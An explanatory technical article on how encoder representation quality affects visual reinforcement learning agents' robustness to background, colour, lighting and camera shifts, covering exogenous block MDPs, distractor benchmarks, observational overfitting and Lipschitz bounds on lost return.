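# How representation quality affects the robustness of visual reinforcement learning to background distractors and observation shift

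## Visual reinforcement learning, encoders and distractors

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In visual reinforcement learning, the agent works from camera images instead of direct measurements such as joint angles and speeds. Cameras are cheap and fit almost any robot, but their images contain details irrelevant to the task, such as the wallpaper, the light or a person walking past. Agents that perform well in one scene often fail when the background, colour or camera position changes, even though the task and the physics stay the same. One explanation is that the fault lies in the encoder, the network that turns an image into a short vector of numbers. If the vector changes when only the background has changed, the rest of the agent receives an unfamiliar input and may choose the wrong action.

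### From image to action

One example is the walker, a simulated two-legged figure from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of control tasks in a physics simulator. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), the walker must move forward in the walker-walk task and stay upright in walker-stand. In this example, a video plays behind the figure. The simulator holds the walker's true state (its position, joint angles and velocities), but the agent never receives it. At each time step, the simulator draws an image x. The encoder φ maps x to a vector φ(x), the representation, and the policy π maps the representation to an action, here a set of joint torques. The simulator then advances the physics, gives the agent a reward and draws the next image. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which ranges from 0 to 1,000 on DeepMind Control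 tasks.

A single frame does not show how fast a leg is moving, so *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the agent a stack of three consecutive colour frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers. "Image" usually means such a stack. The encoder in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) passes the stack through four convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and outputs a vector of 50 numbers. Later work has widely reused this encoder.

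Many visual agents build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm with two networks behind the encoder. The actor is the policy. The critic, Q(φ(x), a), estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a on seeing x. SAC stores its experience as transitions (x, a, r, x′), where r is the reward and x′ the next image, and trains the critic to make this squared error small:

( Q(φ(x), a) − [ r + γ V̄(x′) ] )²

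The discount factor γ, between zero and one, makes distant rewards count for less. V̄(x′) is the estimated value of the next image, the average of Q̄(φ(x′), a′) − α log π(a′ | φ(x′)) over actions a′ that the policy might take there. Q̄ is a copy of the critic that is updated slowly so that the target changes gradually. The term −α log π(a′ | φ(x′)) is a bonus for randomness, weighted by α, that encourages exploration. The actor shifts towards actions that the critic values highly, with the same bonus.

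In plain SAC, the encoder φ has no loss of its own. The critic's error propagates back through Q into φ and adjusts its filters to improve the value estimates. Yarats and colleagues traced part of the instability in their joint training to the actor's gradients and blocked them from the encoder. According to *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021), most later work does the same. With the actor's gradients blocked, the encoder in plain SAC learns about the image only from errors in predicted value.

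Learning a usable encoder is a bottleneck even against a plain background. On walker-walk with no distractor, Yarats and colleagues report a return of 33 for SAC from pixels and 974 for SAC from the true state after 1,000 episodes. On cheetah-run, where a two-legged "cheetah" has to run fast, the returns after 3,000 episodes are 366 from pixels and 836 from the true state.

The value loss can also fail to determine how the encoder will respond to a new background. Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), in *The Distracting Control Suite*, point out that in the original DeepMind Control tasks every change in the image comes from a change in some task-relevant variable. The training data therefore contain no case in which the background moves and the value stays the same, so a good training return is no evidence that the encoder will ignore a new background.

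### Exogenous block MDPs

The usual formal model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In a block MDP, the agent doesn't see the latent state z directly, but receives an image observation x generated from it. Two different latent states never produce the same observation, so each observation determines its latent state, but the agent has to learn the mapping from one to the other.

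*Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) explains that a plain block MDP cannot represent time-correlated noise outside the latent state. A background video is this kind of noise because its frames follow a sequence, so every combination of pose and frame becomes a separate state. With 1,000 distinguishable poses and a 500-frame video, the model has 500,000 states instead of 1,000.

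The exogenous block MDP, or EX-BMDP, removes the waste. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, split the latent state into two parts, z = (s, ξ), whose transitions separate:

p(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(ξ′ | ξ)

The task-relevant state s responds to the agent's actions. The exogenous state ξ evolves by itself and affects neither s nor the reward R(s, a). In an example from Efroni and colleagues, an agent walks past a pond, where s is its position and ξ is the ducks, ripples and sunlight. In the walker task, s is the body's pose and velocity. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) models a background video of N frames by letting ξ be the frame number, with ξ′ = (ξ + 1) mod N. A walker with a thousand poses still has a thousand task-relevant states, however long the video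 is. Efroni and colleagues prove that when s evolves nearly deterministically, an algorithm can explore such a process using an amount of data that grows polynomially with the number of values of s and does not depend directly on the number of values of ξ.

In this model, x determines z, so some function recovers (s, ξ) from the image. Dropping ξ from its output leaves s. Luo and colleagues call the composite function φ∗ the oracle encoder, and it is the ideal encoder under the model. Agents do not have access to φ∗ during training because they do not observe s, but it is the standard for judging learned encoders.

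Efroni and colleagues describe s as the information that the agent can manipulate. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) notes that one process can have several valid splits, and seeks the one with the fewest values of s. However, parts of the scene that the agent cannot control can still be relevant to its task. In reacher-easy, an arm has to reach a target whose position changes between episodes. Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* that the arm's actions do not affect the target, yet the target determines the reward. Under Luo and colleagues' definition, in which reward depends only on s and a, the target belongs to s, and an encoder that kept only the controllable parts of the scene would lose it.

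The strict independence of ξ is an idealisation. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) notes that it is stronger than the condition in earlier work on exogenous MDPs. In *RePo*, Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023) prefer a looser notion, "spurious variation", which also covers visual features that depend on the task state without influencing it. The walker's shadow, for example, moves with the legs but exerts no force on them. The block assumption can also fail. If a swinging camera hides a leg, the image no longer determines s, and an encoder can at best infer the leg's position from earlier frames.

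### Learning with distractors and transferring to new ones

An observation shift changes how the same underlying states look between training and testing. In an EX-BMDP, the dynamics of s and the reward stay fixed while the distribution of ξ changes. Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, write the shift as a function f on images, so the agent acts by π(φ(x)) in training and by π(φ(f(x))) in testing. The function may alter colours, background or camera pose, but not the physical structure of the body.

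Suppose the walker trains in front of ten videos. Testing it with the same ten is in-distribution, while testing it with an eleventh is out-of-distribution, as is testing it with any video after training against a plain background. In-distribution testing measures whether an agent can learn at all while much of the image changes for reasons unrelated to reward. Out-of-distribution testing measures transfer. An agent that learns successfully may still fail to transfer, because its encoder can discard the ten training videos using features specific to them. Zhu and colleagues report this limitation in their own method, whose encoder is resilient to variation present in training but may behave erratically on images from a new environment. Luo and colleagues criticize earlier studies for failing to separate the question of learning with distractors from that of transfer.

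The usual measure of transfer is the generalisation gap, the return in the training environment minus the return in the test environment. A walker that earns 900 against a plain background and 300 against a video background has a gap of 600. The gap needs to be interpreted alongside the returns, because a walker that falls over immediately in both settings might earn 30 in each and have a gap of zero.

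### Stability and sufficiency

The same state of the walker can be observed without a distractor, as x, or with one, as f(x). The representation deviation is the distance between the encoder φ's outputs for the two observations, ‖φ(x) − φ(f(x))‖. The policy deviation is the distance between the actions that the policy π then produces, ‖π(φ(x)) − π(φ(f(x)))‖. An encoder is stable if its representation deviation is low. Identical representations always produce identical actions, but different representations can too, since the policy may give no weight to the coordinates that changed.

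A sufficient representation keeps all the information needed to predict reward and act well. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines two forms of sufficiency. The first uses Q∗, the return that an optimal agent would collect after a given action. A representation is Q∗-sufficient if any two states that share a representation also have the same Q∗ for every action. A weaker condition, π∗-sufficiency, requires only that such states share the same optimal policy. A π∗-sufficient representation can express the best policy, but reinforcement learning on top of it is not guaranteed to find it. The paper's example of insufficiency is a self-driving car whose representation omits the colour of the traffic light.

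A stable representation is useful only if it is also sufficient, meaning that it keeps the information the policy needs to act well. An encoder with φ(x) = 0 for every image has a representation deviation of exactly zero, because no change of video, colour or camera angle alters its output. But the policy then receives the same input whether the walker is upright or on its back, so it can only repeat one fixed action or draw from one fixed distribution of actions. This is complete collapse. Partial collapse is harder to notice and also harmful. In a four-state example that Rakelly and colleagues construct, merging two states that require different actions halves the achievable return, from 1.0 to 0.5. Collapse is also a risk in practice. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, train an encoder to give altered and unaltered images matching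 vectors, and acknowledge that the all-zero encoder is a trivial solution to that objective. To avoid this solution, they rely partly on the reinforcement learning loss, which requires information about the image.

Sufficiency does not guarantee stability either. If φ(x) = x, the representation is the raw image, which under the block assumption contains all the information about s. But changing the background video alters most of the pixels, while bending a knee alters few, so two images of the same pose in front of different videos will usually be further apart than two images of different poses in front of the same video. Freed and colleagues make the same point about their own training objective, which measures how far an encoder is from sufficiency. An encoder that preserves the entire history of observations satisfies this objective, so they need a separate constraint to encourage the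 encoder to discard distractors, and they limit how much information the vector can carry.

Luo and colleagues define "perfect denoising" as mapping images with the same s to the same vector and images with different s to different vectors. The oracle encoder meets both conditions.

### The test beds

Most experiments use the DeepMind Control tasks and change the image but not the physics. Realistic ManiSkill does the same with a simulated robot arm.

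| Test bed | What varies in the image besides the task | Usual training scene | Test scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Control | Nothing | Plain | The same |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark, color-hard | Colours of background, floor and body | Plain | Random colours |
| The same, video-easy | The backdrop; the floor stays | Plain | Videos |
| The same, video-hard | The whole surroundings, floor included | Plain | Videos |
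| Distracting Control Suite | Background video, object colours, camera pose | Plain or distracting | Familiar or held-out distractors |
| Realistic ManiSkill | The indoor scene behind the arm | Rooms from a fixed pool | Rooms from the same pool |

Hansen and Wang introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark (DMC-GB) as a pure test of transfer. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021) left out the benchmark's color-easy level as already solved. Besides changing the scenery, video-hard removes the floor and the walker's shadow, as *Focus On What Matters* (2024) notes, and an agent may have learned to use either as a cue. *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* (2026) still reports results on both video-hard and color-hard.

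The Distracting Control Suite of Stone and colleagues adds camera changes, and gives both colour and camera changes a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. At the maximum, the camera can swing through 90 degrees and move to between half and two and a half times its original distance. Backgrounds come from up to 60 videos. Each kind of distractor can stay fixed for an episode or change smoothly from frame to frame. For the walker, the floor stays opaque because it matters to the task, so a video background removes less of the scene than video-hard does.

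Scores on this suite are comparable only when the protocol is the same. *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* trains on plain scenes and uses the suite as a transfer test. Freed and colleagues train with all three kinds of distractor at the easy setting, using four background videos, and test with four other videos. Zhu and colleagues use a similarly named "Distracted DeepMind Control Suite" in which only the background changes.

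Zhu and colleagues also built Realistic ManiSkill, which places tasks such as lifting a cube or turning a tap in front of real indoor scenes from the Matterport3D dataset. The simulator loads a random scene at the start of each episode, from a pool of 90 in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* and 88 in the version Freed and colleagues ran. They draw training and test scenes from the same pool, so their scores measure learning among varied backgrounds, not transfer to an unfamiliar room.

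## How agents fail when the scene changes

An agent can earn full reward in training by relying on parts of the image that will look different in the test scene. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, called this failure observational overfitting, meaning that the agent fits properties of the image that are irrelevant to the underlying dynamics. In their example, from the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, the agent trains on 47 levels, where it earns reward by moving right, and is then tested on 11 new ones. Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence an agent's choices, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. These features track progress through a level, because the timer advances and the scenery scrolls backwards as Sonic runs forwards.

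An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 reward. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, reward on the new levels rose by about a tenth, from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation between runs of 40. The new levels also have new layouts, so the experiment does not show how much of the remaining difficulty is visual.

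### Why training reward does not rule out the shortcut

Song and colleagues isolate the visual part by keeping the dynamics fixed and changing only how the state s appears. In level θ, the agent observes h(f(s), g_θ(s)). Here f produces the features that all levels share, such as the character and the monsters, and g_θ produces the features specific to level θ, such as its background. The function h combines them. Both f and g_θ depend on s, so the agent can infer the state from either.

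The linear case makes the problem exact. Let the observation consist of two blocks, W_c s (shared) and W_θ s (level-specific), where both matrices satisfy WᵀW = I and so lose no information. Suppose the best action is Ps. Then for any number α, the policy

a = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = Ps

is optimal on the training level. On a new level θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α) P W_θᵀW_θ′ s, which is generally wrong. The policy with α = 1 ignores the background and transfers, but it earns exactly the same training reward as the others. Song and colleagues prove that in a one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from random initial weights cannot remove the background term, so a generalisation gap must appear. In their multi-step simulations, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions.

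Agents find it harder to rely on the shortcut when they train on more levels. In one test, the agents saw only the level-specific block, so they could succeed only by memorising each level. Greater capacity did not lead to more memorisation. A small convolutional network memorised 30 levels but not 50. A network with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, memorised two levels but not five, and a deeper version of it could not memorise two.

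This background differs from the exogenous state ξ of an EX-BMDP, such as a video playing behind the walker. A plain DeepMind Control scene is more like Sonic because everything that moves in it, including the walker's shadow, moves with the task.

### The 2021 Distracting Control Suite experiments

Stone and colleagues measured how much such changes reduce performance. They trained agents for 500,000 environment steps on each of six DeepMind Control tasks, with five random seeds per task, and evaluated each agent over 100 episodes. They compared SAC with QT-Opt, which has no actor network and instead searches for the action with the highest critic value. Each algorithm ran without random cropping, with one random crop per image (RAD), and with an average over two crops (DrQ). On clean images, scores depended heavily on cropping, with SAC averaging 265 without it and 836 with RAD.

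In the first experiment, the agents trained on clean images and met one kind of distractor at test time. The best methods lost half their score at these settings:

- **Camera scale 0.2.** The camera can swing or roll by up to 18 degrees and stand at 0.9 to 1.3 times its original distance.
- **Colour scale 0.6.** The red, green and blue values of each object can each move by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.
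- **Background weight below 0.1.** The image behind the agent is still more than nine-tenths the original backdrop, with a faint video blended in.

The three scales have different units, so 0.6 on one can't be compared directly with 0.2 on another. Still, a barely visible video lowered performance as much as a large change of colour. Distractors that moved during an episode appeared to have the same effect as those that stayed still.

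In the second experiment, the agents also trained with the distractors. This helped most against background changes, less against camera changes, and little against colour changes. For backgrounds, Stone and colleagues varied the number of training videos and tested the agents on those videos and on 30 unseen ones. As the number of training videos grew, scores on those videos fell, while scores on the unseen videos rose and then levelled off. More variety therefore made training harder and improved transfer only to a limited extent. Agents scored better with moving cameras and playing videos than with fixed camera poses and still frames, perhaps because they saw a new variation at every frame instead of once per episode.

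Stone and colleagues then combined all three kinds of distractor in training and testing. Their easy benchmark uses camera and colour scales of 0.1 and four videos, and their medium benchmark uses scales of 0.2 and eight videos. The table gives average returns over the six tasks.

| Method | Clean | Easy, static | Easy, moving | Medium, static | Medium, moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 265 | 94 | 98 | 76 | 86 |
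| SAC + RAD | 836 | 182 | 270 | 113 | 89 |
| SAC + DrQ | 808 | 166 | 199 | 126 | 89 |
| QT-Opt | 372 | 149 | 118 | 109 | 87 |
| QT-Opt + RAD | 820 | 317 | 343 | 165 | 103 |
| QT-Opt + DrQ | 801 | 299 | 265 | 170 | 102 |

Scores on clean images did not predict how the methods ranked under distractors. SAC with RAD led on clean images but fell well behind QT-Opt with RAD on the easy benchmark. On the medium benchmark with moving distractors, the methods barely beat a "blind" agent whose camera pointed away from the task.

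Combining the changes also hurt performance more than their separate effects would predict. On the easy static setting, QT-Opt with RAD kept 88% of its clean score under camera changes alone, 92% under colour changes and 60% under new backgrounds. If the effects were independent, it would have kept about 48% under all three, but it kept 39%. On the medium moving setting, the same calculation predicts 39%, but the agent kept 13%. The shortfall appeared in all 16 combinations of cropped method and setting that Stone and colleagues compared. Because every agent had the same 500,000 steps, some of these low scores may reflect slow learning rather than a limit on what the method can learn. Researchers still use the suite with that number of steps, and Freed and colleagues did so in 2026 with much better agents.

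### Lighting, texture and viewpoint since 2025

Newer agents still struggle when the background changes, although some training methods greatly reduce the problem. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained nine agents on clean DeepMind Control images and tested them under seven kinds of shift. When a video replaced the whole surroundings, the normalised score of TD-MPC2, which plans by predicting future representations with a learned model, fell to about 0.05. SimGRL, which trains on images with unrelated pictures blended into them, scored about 0.79 on the same test. Under strong changes in background colour or light colour, TD-MPC2 scored about 0.32.

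None of the nine agents that Park and colleagues tested kept reliable control when the camera was rotated, and all of their scores dropped sharply. The rotations, some fixed and some moving, did not appear in training and were tested separately from the study's seven shifts, which included small camera displacements. Rotations are harder to handle than new backgrounds partly because they move and foreshorten the walker itself, whereas a new background changes only the pixels around it. A filter that measured the angle of a knee from the side no longer measures that angle after a rotation. In cartpole-swingup, a rotation can push the body out of view, and then no encoder can recover its position from the current image.

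How much an agent's performance drops depends heavily on what changes in the scene. In *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a two-dimensional platform game in which they could alter one visual factor while keeping the physics and rewards fixed. They trained a convolutional agent with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 34 pairs of training and test scenes, with ten seeds each. Image filters, such as changes in brightness or hue, cut the success rate from 0.83 to 0.11, and added lights cut it from 0.82 to 0.16. New backgrounds cut it from 0.90 to 0.42, while changes in the character's appearance reduced it by only about a fifth.

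The filter result may differ from the mild effect of colour in the Distracting Control Suite for two reasons. The suite recolours individual objects within a limited range around their original colours, whereas a filter changes every pixel at once. The suite's most robust agents also trained with random crops, and this agent did not. Cherepanov and colleagues chose their 34 pairs after a trial run with the same kind of agent, and they warn against treating their order of difficulty as universal.

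In their background tests, an agent trained against black lost 93% of its success rate on a set of 128 background images, while an agent trained on three background images lost none of its success rate on a new one. Return and distance travelled can hide such failures. Under the filters, the character still covered 88% of its usual distance but seldom finished the level.

Results for viewpoint changes are similar in robot manipulation, though they come mostly from agents that learned by imitating demonstrations. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The table gives success rates in per cent.

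| Model | Original | New background | New lighting | New camera view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ten models | 91 | 68 | 61 | 28 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 92 | 86 | 60 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95 | 93 | 68 | 17 |
| π0 | 94 | 79 | 80 | 16 |
| RIPT-VLA (uses reinforcement learning) | 98 | 90 | 88 | 58 |

Part of the apparent robustness comes from a second camera on the robot's wrist. The viewpoint test moves only the external camera, so the wrist view is unaffected. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. A model may therefore succeed under a lighting change because the wrist view hardly changed, rather than because its encoder ignores lighting.

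Scores on this benchmark have since risen, but camera changes remain harder than background changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports scores of 94.1% under new backgrounds, 86.8% under new lighting and 60.9% under new camera views. The best competing model scored 14.9 points higher under new camera views. A policy trained from one camera position did much worse in *InfiNoVA* (2026), succeeding in only 7.5% of trials from random positions, a relative loss of 88.5%.

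In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning (PPO) to fine-tune two vision-language-action models on a simulated pick-and-place task. π0.5 succeeded in 63.5% of trials with unseen table textures and 28.5% under unseen lighting. OpenVLA succeeded in 87.0% and 72.1%, so how much a given shift hurts performance also depends on the model. In a separate experiment, π0.5 did much worse just outside the range of camera angles it was trained on. After training with rotations between 0 and 20 degrees, it averaged 71% success within that range, but only 27.9% at 24 degrees and 20.6% at 28.

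### Why these tests do not locate the fault

These experiments all change the image and measure the agent's return. For a policy that acts on the current image, Cherepanov and colleagues define an induced policy by averaging the policy's action probabilities over all the images that a scene can produce for a given state. They prove that acting from images in that scene gives the same return as following the induced policy with direct access to the state. If the physics and rewards stay fixed, a drop in return must therefore come from a change in how the agent maps states to actions. But that mapping includes the renderer, the encoder and the policy, and the theorem does not separate the encoder's effect from the policy's.

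The same drop in return can come from an unstable encoder or a sensitive policy. Suppose a new background moves one agent's representation by 0.1, and its policy changes the action by 10 units for each unit of movement. A second agent's representation moves by 1, but its policy changes the action by only 1 unit for each unit of movement. Both actions change by 1 unit, so the two agents can lose the same return even though the first encoder is ten times more stable.

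Training also makes it harder to tell which part of an agent caused a failure. In Stone and colleagues' SAC agents, only the critic's error trained the shared encoder, so a poor value estimate could have harmed the training of the encoder, the actor, or both. In QT-Opt, the critic also chooses the action at test time, so an unfamiliar vector can cause a mistake directly through the value function. In TD-MPC2, the learned dynamics model is another possible source of failure, because it can magnify a small encoder error as it predicts several steps ahead.

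Some recent failures lie partly outside the image encoder. In *ViewPACT*, Tu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that several robot policies relied on readings of the robot's own state, which reach the policy without passing through the image encoder. Hiding those readings sharply reduced success, and retraining from images alone recovered much of the loss. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) changed the coordinates in which a robot policy expresses its actions, and some of its largest gains came under camera shifts. In *The Latent Bridge* (2026), extra text in the input flipped the preferred action of game-playing agents in 70% to 90% of cases. Retraining only the action head repaired the failure in two games but did harm in a third, Seaquest. The shift was in text, not images, but the result shows that an action head can fail on unfamiliar input while the rest of the system works.

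Researchers need access to the representation to separate the causes of failure. In a simulator, they can measure how much the representation and the policy's action each change between the same two images. If the representation barely changes but the action changes a lot, the policy is too sensitive to small changes in the representation.

Another test freezes the encoder and trains a new controller on its output, as *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does in a small synthetic task. For the walker, the new controller would train on representations of the shifted images. If it restored the return, the encoder must have kept the necessary information, but in a new form that the old policy could not use. If it failed, the information might be missing from the representation or from the images themselves. Training a new encoder on the same shifted images would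 help show which.

Neither outcome shows whether a more stable encoder would have prevented the original failure. Testing this requires varying only the encoder. Researchers would freeze several encoders, train a new policy on each using the same procedure and clean images, and test all the resulting agents under the same shift. Repeating this with different policy networks on each encoder would show how much of the performance drop comes from the encoder and how much comes from the policy.

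## The mathematical link between representation stability and return

Lyu and colleagues proved a theorem that gives an upper limit on the return an agent can lose when a distractor changes its representations by a given amount. The theorem assumes that the environment and the policy respond smoothly to small changes. A small change in the representation then causes a small change in the action, which causes a small change in reward, and these reward changes add up over the episode. However, the proof ignores how a wrong action affects later states, and correcting this can make the limit much larger.

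### The assumptions

Lyu and colleagues express smoothness through Lipschitz constants. A function g has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, so that ‖g(u) − g(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖. They treat the image x from the plain training scene as the state, which is reasonable if nothing but the task varies in that scene. They then assume the following for all states x and y and all actions a and b:

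- **Dynamics.** A change in the current state changes the next state by at most L_t1‖x − y‖, and a change in the action changes it by at most L_t2‖a − b‖.
- **Policy.** A change in the representation changes the action by at most L_π1‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖.
- **Reward.** A change in the state changes the reward by at most L_r1‖x − y‖, and a change in the action changes it by at most L_r2‖a − b‖.
- **Encoder.** A change in the plain image changes the representation by at most L_φ‖x − y‖.
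- **Distractor.** The representation deviation ‖φ(f(x)) − φ(x)‖ is at most ρ for every state x.

The proof also has to deal with randomness. Normally, the next state is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the action, so a change of policy also changes the distribution of episodes. Lyu and colleagues separate the two by reparameterisation. They make all the random draws ω_0, ω_1, …, ω_T before the episode starts, from distributions that do not depend on the policy. The rest of the episode is then deterministic:

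x_0 = I(ω_0),  a_t = π(φ(x_t)),  x_{t+1} = T(x_t, a_t, ω_t)

The function I sets the starting state and T advances the physics. If random gusts of wind push the walker, for example, ω_t is the gust at step t. Two agents can then face the same gusts, and any difference between their episodes comes from their actions. *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) used this method for agents without an encoder or distractors, and Lyu and colleagues later added both.

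Smooth dynamics are a strong assumption for a walking robot. When a foot is just above the floor, a tiny difference in height determines whether it makes contact, and contact changes its velocity abruptly. Lyu and colleagues can allow jumps of limited size by adding constants to the bound. They acknowledge that the theory fails if the jumps have no limit, and that simulated environments such as DMC-GB often do not meet the conditions for reparameterisation.

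Their check of the policy assumption is weak. They sampled 10,000 pairs of states from ten walker-walk trajectories and found the largest ratio of action change to representation change. Any finite sample of distinct representations has a largest ratio, so finding one cannot show that the ratio is bounded everywhere. It only gives a lower bound on L_π1. With a video background, the largest ratio of squared distances was 24 for DrQ and 7.8 for PIE-G, whose encoder was pre-trained on photographs. Taking square roots, L_π1 is at least 4.9 for DrQ and 2.8 for PIE-G.

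### From representation deviation to lost return

Suppose the distractor changes only what the agent sees, so the dynamics and starting states stay the same. At a given state x_t, the action changes by at most

‖π(φ(f(x_t))) − π(φ(x_t))‖ ≤ L_π1 ‖φ(f(x_t)) − φ(x_t)‖ ≤ L_π1 ρ

The reward at that step therefore changes by at most L_r2 L_π1 ρ. A reward t steps into the episode has weight γ^t, and the weights over T + 1 steps add up to (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ). Multiplying the two gives the distractor term of the theorem:

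L_r2 · L_π1 · ρ · (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ)

For example, let L_r2 = 0.1, L_π1 = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, with an episode of 1,000 steps. Since 0.99^1000 is about 0.00004, the last factor is about 100. A representation deviation of ρ = 0.2 gives a limit of 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.0, and ρ = 2 gives 10. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, these limits are about 1% and 10% of the maximum discounted return, which is about 100. Without discounting, the last factor is 1,000, and the limits become 10 and 100 points on the usual scale of 0 to 1,000.

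The result is sensitive to the policy's constant. With L_π1 = 4.9, the minimum found for DrQ, the discounted limits rise to 9.8 and 98, and the second would allow the agent to lose nearly all of its return.

The full theorem has further terms for other differences between training and testing. Let ζ be the largest change in the next state caused by altered physics, and ε the largest change in the starting state. Lyu and colleagues define two combined constants:

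ν = L_t1 + L_t2 L_π1 L_φ  and  λ = L_r1 + L_r2 L_π1 L_φ

The constant ν limits how much a difference between two states can grow in one step, and λ limits how much that difference can affect the reward. Altered physics adds λζ Σ γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1) to the bound on the change in return, and an altered starting state adds λε Σ γ^t ν^t, where both sums run over the steps of the episode. Both terms are zero when only the background changes.

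The last two terms arise because the agent trains on a finite number of episodes, n, so its average training return may differ from its expected return. One term is proportional to √(m/n), where m is the number of policy parameters, and the other to 1/√n. For a policy with a million parameters and 500 training episodes, √(m/n) is already about 45, and it is then multiplied by a constant that grows with powers of ν. Wang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a bound of this type can be extremely large for big networks. The analysis of these terms also assumes that the agent trains on episodes from its current policy, whereas SAC reuses experience gathered by earlier versions of the policy.

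### When wrong actions change later states

Lyu and colleagues derive the distractor term using the same states x_t for both agents. They compare the rewards for two different actions at x_t, then assume both actions lead to the same x_{t+1}. The calculation therefore bounds the reward lost by choosing different actions along a fixed path. It leaves out the effect of those actions on later states, such as the different pose a walker will be in after pushing off too weakly.

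The loss in a real episode depends on how far the two paths separate. Let x_t be the state of the agent without the distractor, x′_t the state of the agent with it, and δ_t = ‖x′_t − x_t‖ the distance between them. Both agents start in the same state, so δ_0 = 0. Their actions can differ because of the distractor, which accounts for at most L_π1 ρ, and because they are now in different states, which accounts for at most L_π1 L_φ δ_t. Applying the dynamics assumption gives

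δ_{t+1} ≤ L_t1 δ_t + L_t2 (L_π1 ρ + L_π1 L_φ δ_t) = ν δ_t + L_t2 L_π1 ρ

Repeating this step from δ_0 = 0 gives δ_t ≤ L_t2 L_π1 ρ (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1), or t · L_t2 L_π1 ρ if ν is exactly 1. The reward at step t can then differ by λδ_t in addition to the original L_r2 L_π1 ρ. The corrected limit is therefore the original distractor term plus

λ · L_t2 L_π1 ρ · Σ γ^t (ν^t − 1)/(ν − 1)

This is the theorem's term for altered physics, with ζ = L_t2 L_π1 ρ. A distractor that misleads the policy affects the bound in the same way as a small change in the physics at every step.

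The effect of the correction depends mainly on ν. If ν is below 1, differences between states fade, and δ_t never exceeds L_t2 L_π1 ρ / (1 − ν). The bound on δ_t grows linearly if ν is 1 and exponentially if ν is above 1. Discounting can offset exponential growth only if γν is below 1, so for γ = 0.99, ν must be below about 1.0101.

The table continues the example with ρ = 0.2, for which the original limit was 1.0. It assumes L_t2 = 0.1, L_r1 = 0.1 and L_φ = 1, and varies L_t1 to change ν.

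| ν | Limit on the distance between states after 100 steps | Corrected limit on lost discounted return over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 1.01 | 1.7 | 129 |
| 1.05 | 26 | More than 10^16 |

The agent cannot lose more than about 100, so the last two limits give no information. Raising ν from 0.90 to 1.01 is enough to make the bound useless, even though the encoder is equally stable in both cases.

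In a simulation by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, a disturbance that repeated at every step widened the generalisation gap far more than a single disturbance at the start. They used a simple environment with linear dynamics and 128-step episodes. Increasing a shift in the starting state from size 1 to size 1,000 raised the gap only from 0.48 to 0.53, while the same increase in a shift to the dynamics raised it from 11 to 73,300. A background video acts on the policy at every step, so its effects can accumulate in the same way.

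### Feedback can prevent the explosion

A value of ν above 1 permits exponential growth but does not prove that it happens. Lipschitz constants measure the size of a response but not its direction, so a bound built from them counts a correction as another disturbance. For example, in the one-dimensional system x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + a_t, any distance from zero grows by 10% per step without control. The policy a_t = −0.6x_t pushes the state back, so the distance halves at each step. But the calculation adds the two magnitudes and gives ν = 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. If a distractor adds 0.1 to every action, the state settles at a distance of 0.2 from zero, whereas the bound allows about 5,800 after 20 steps.

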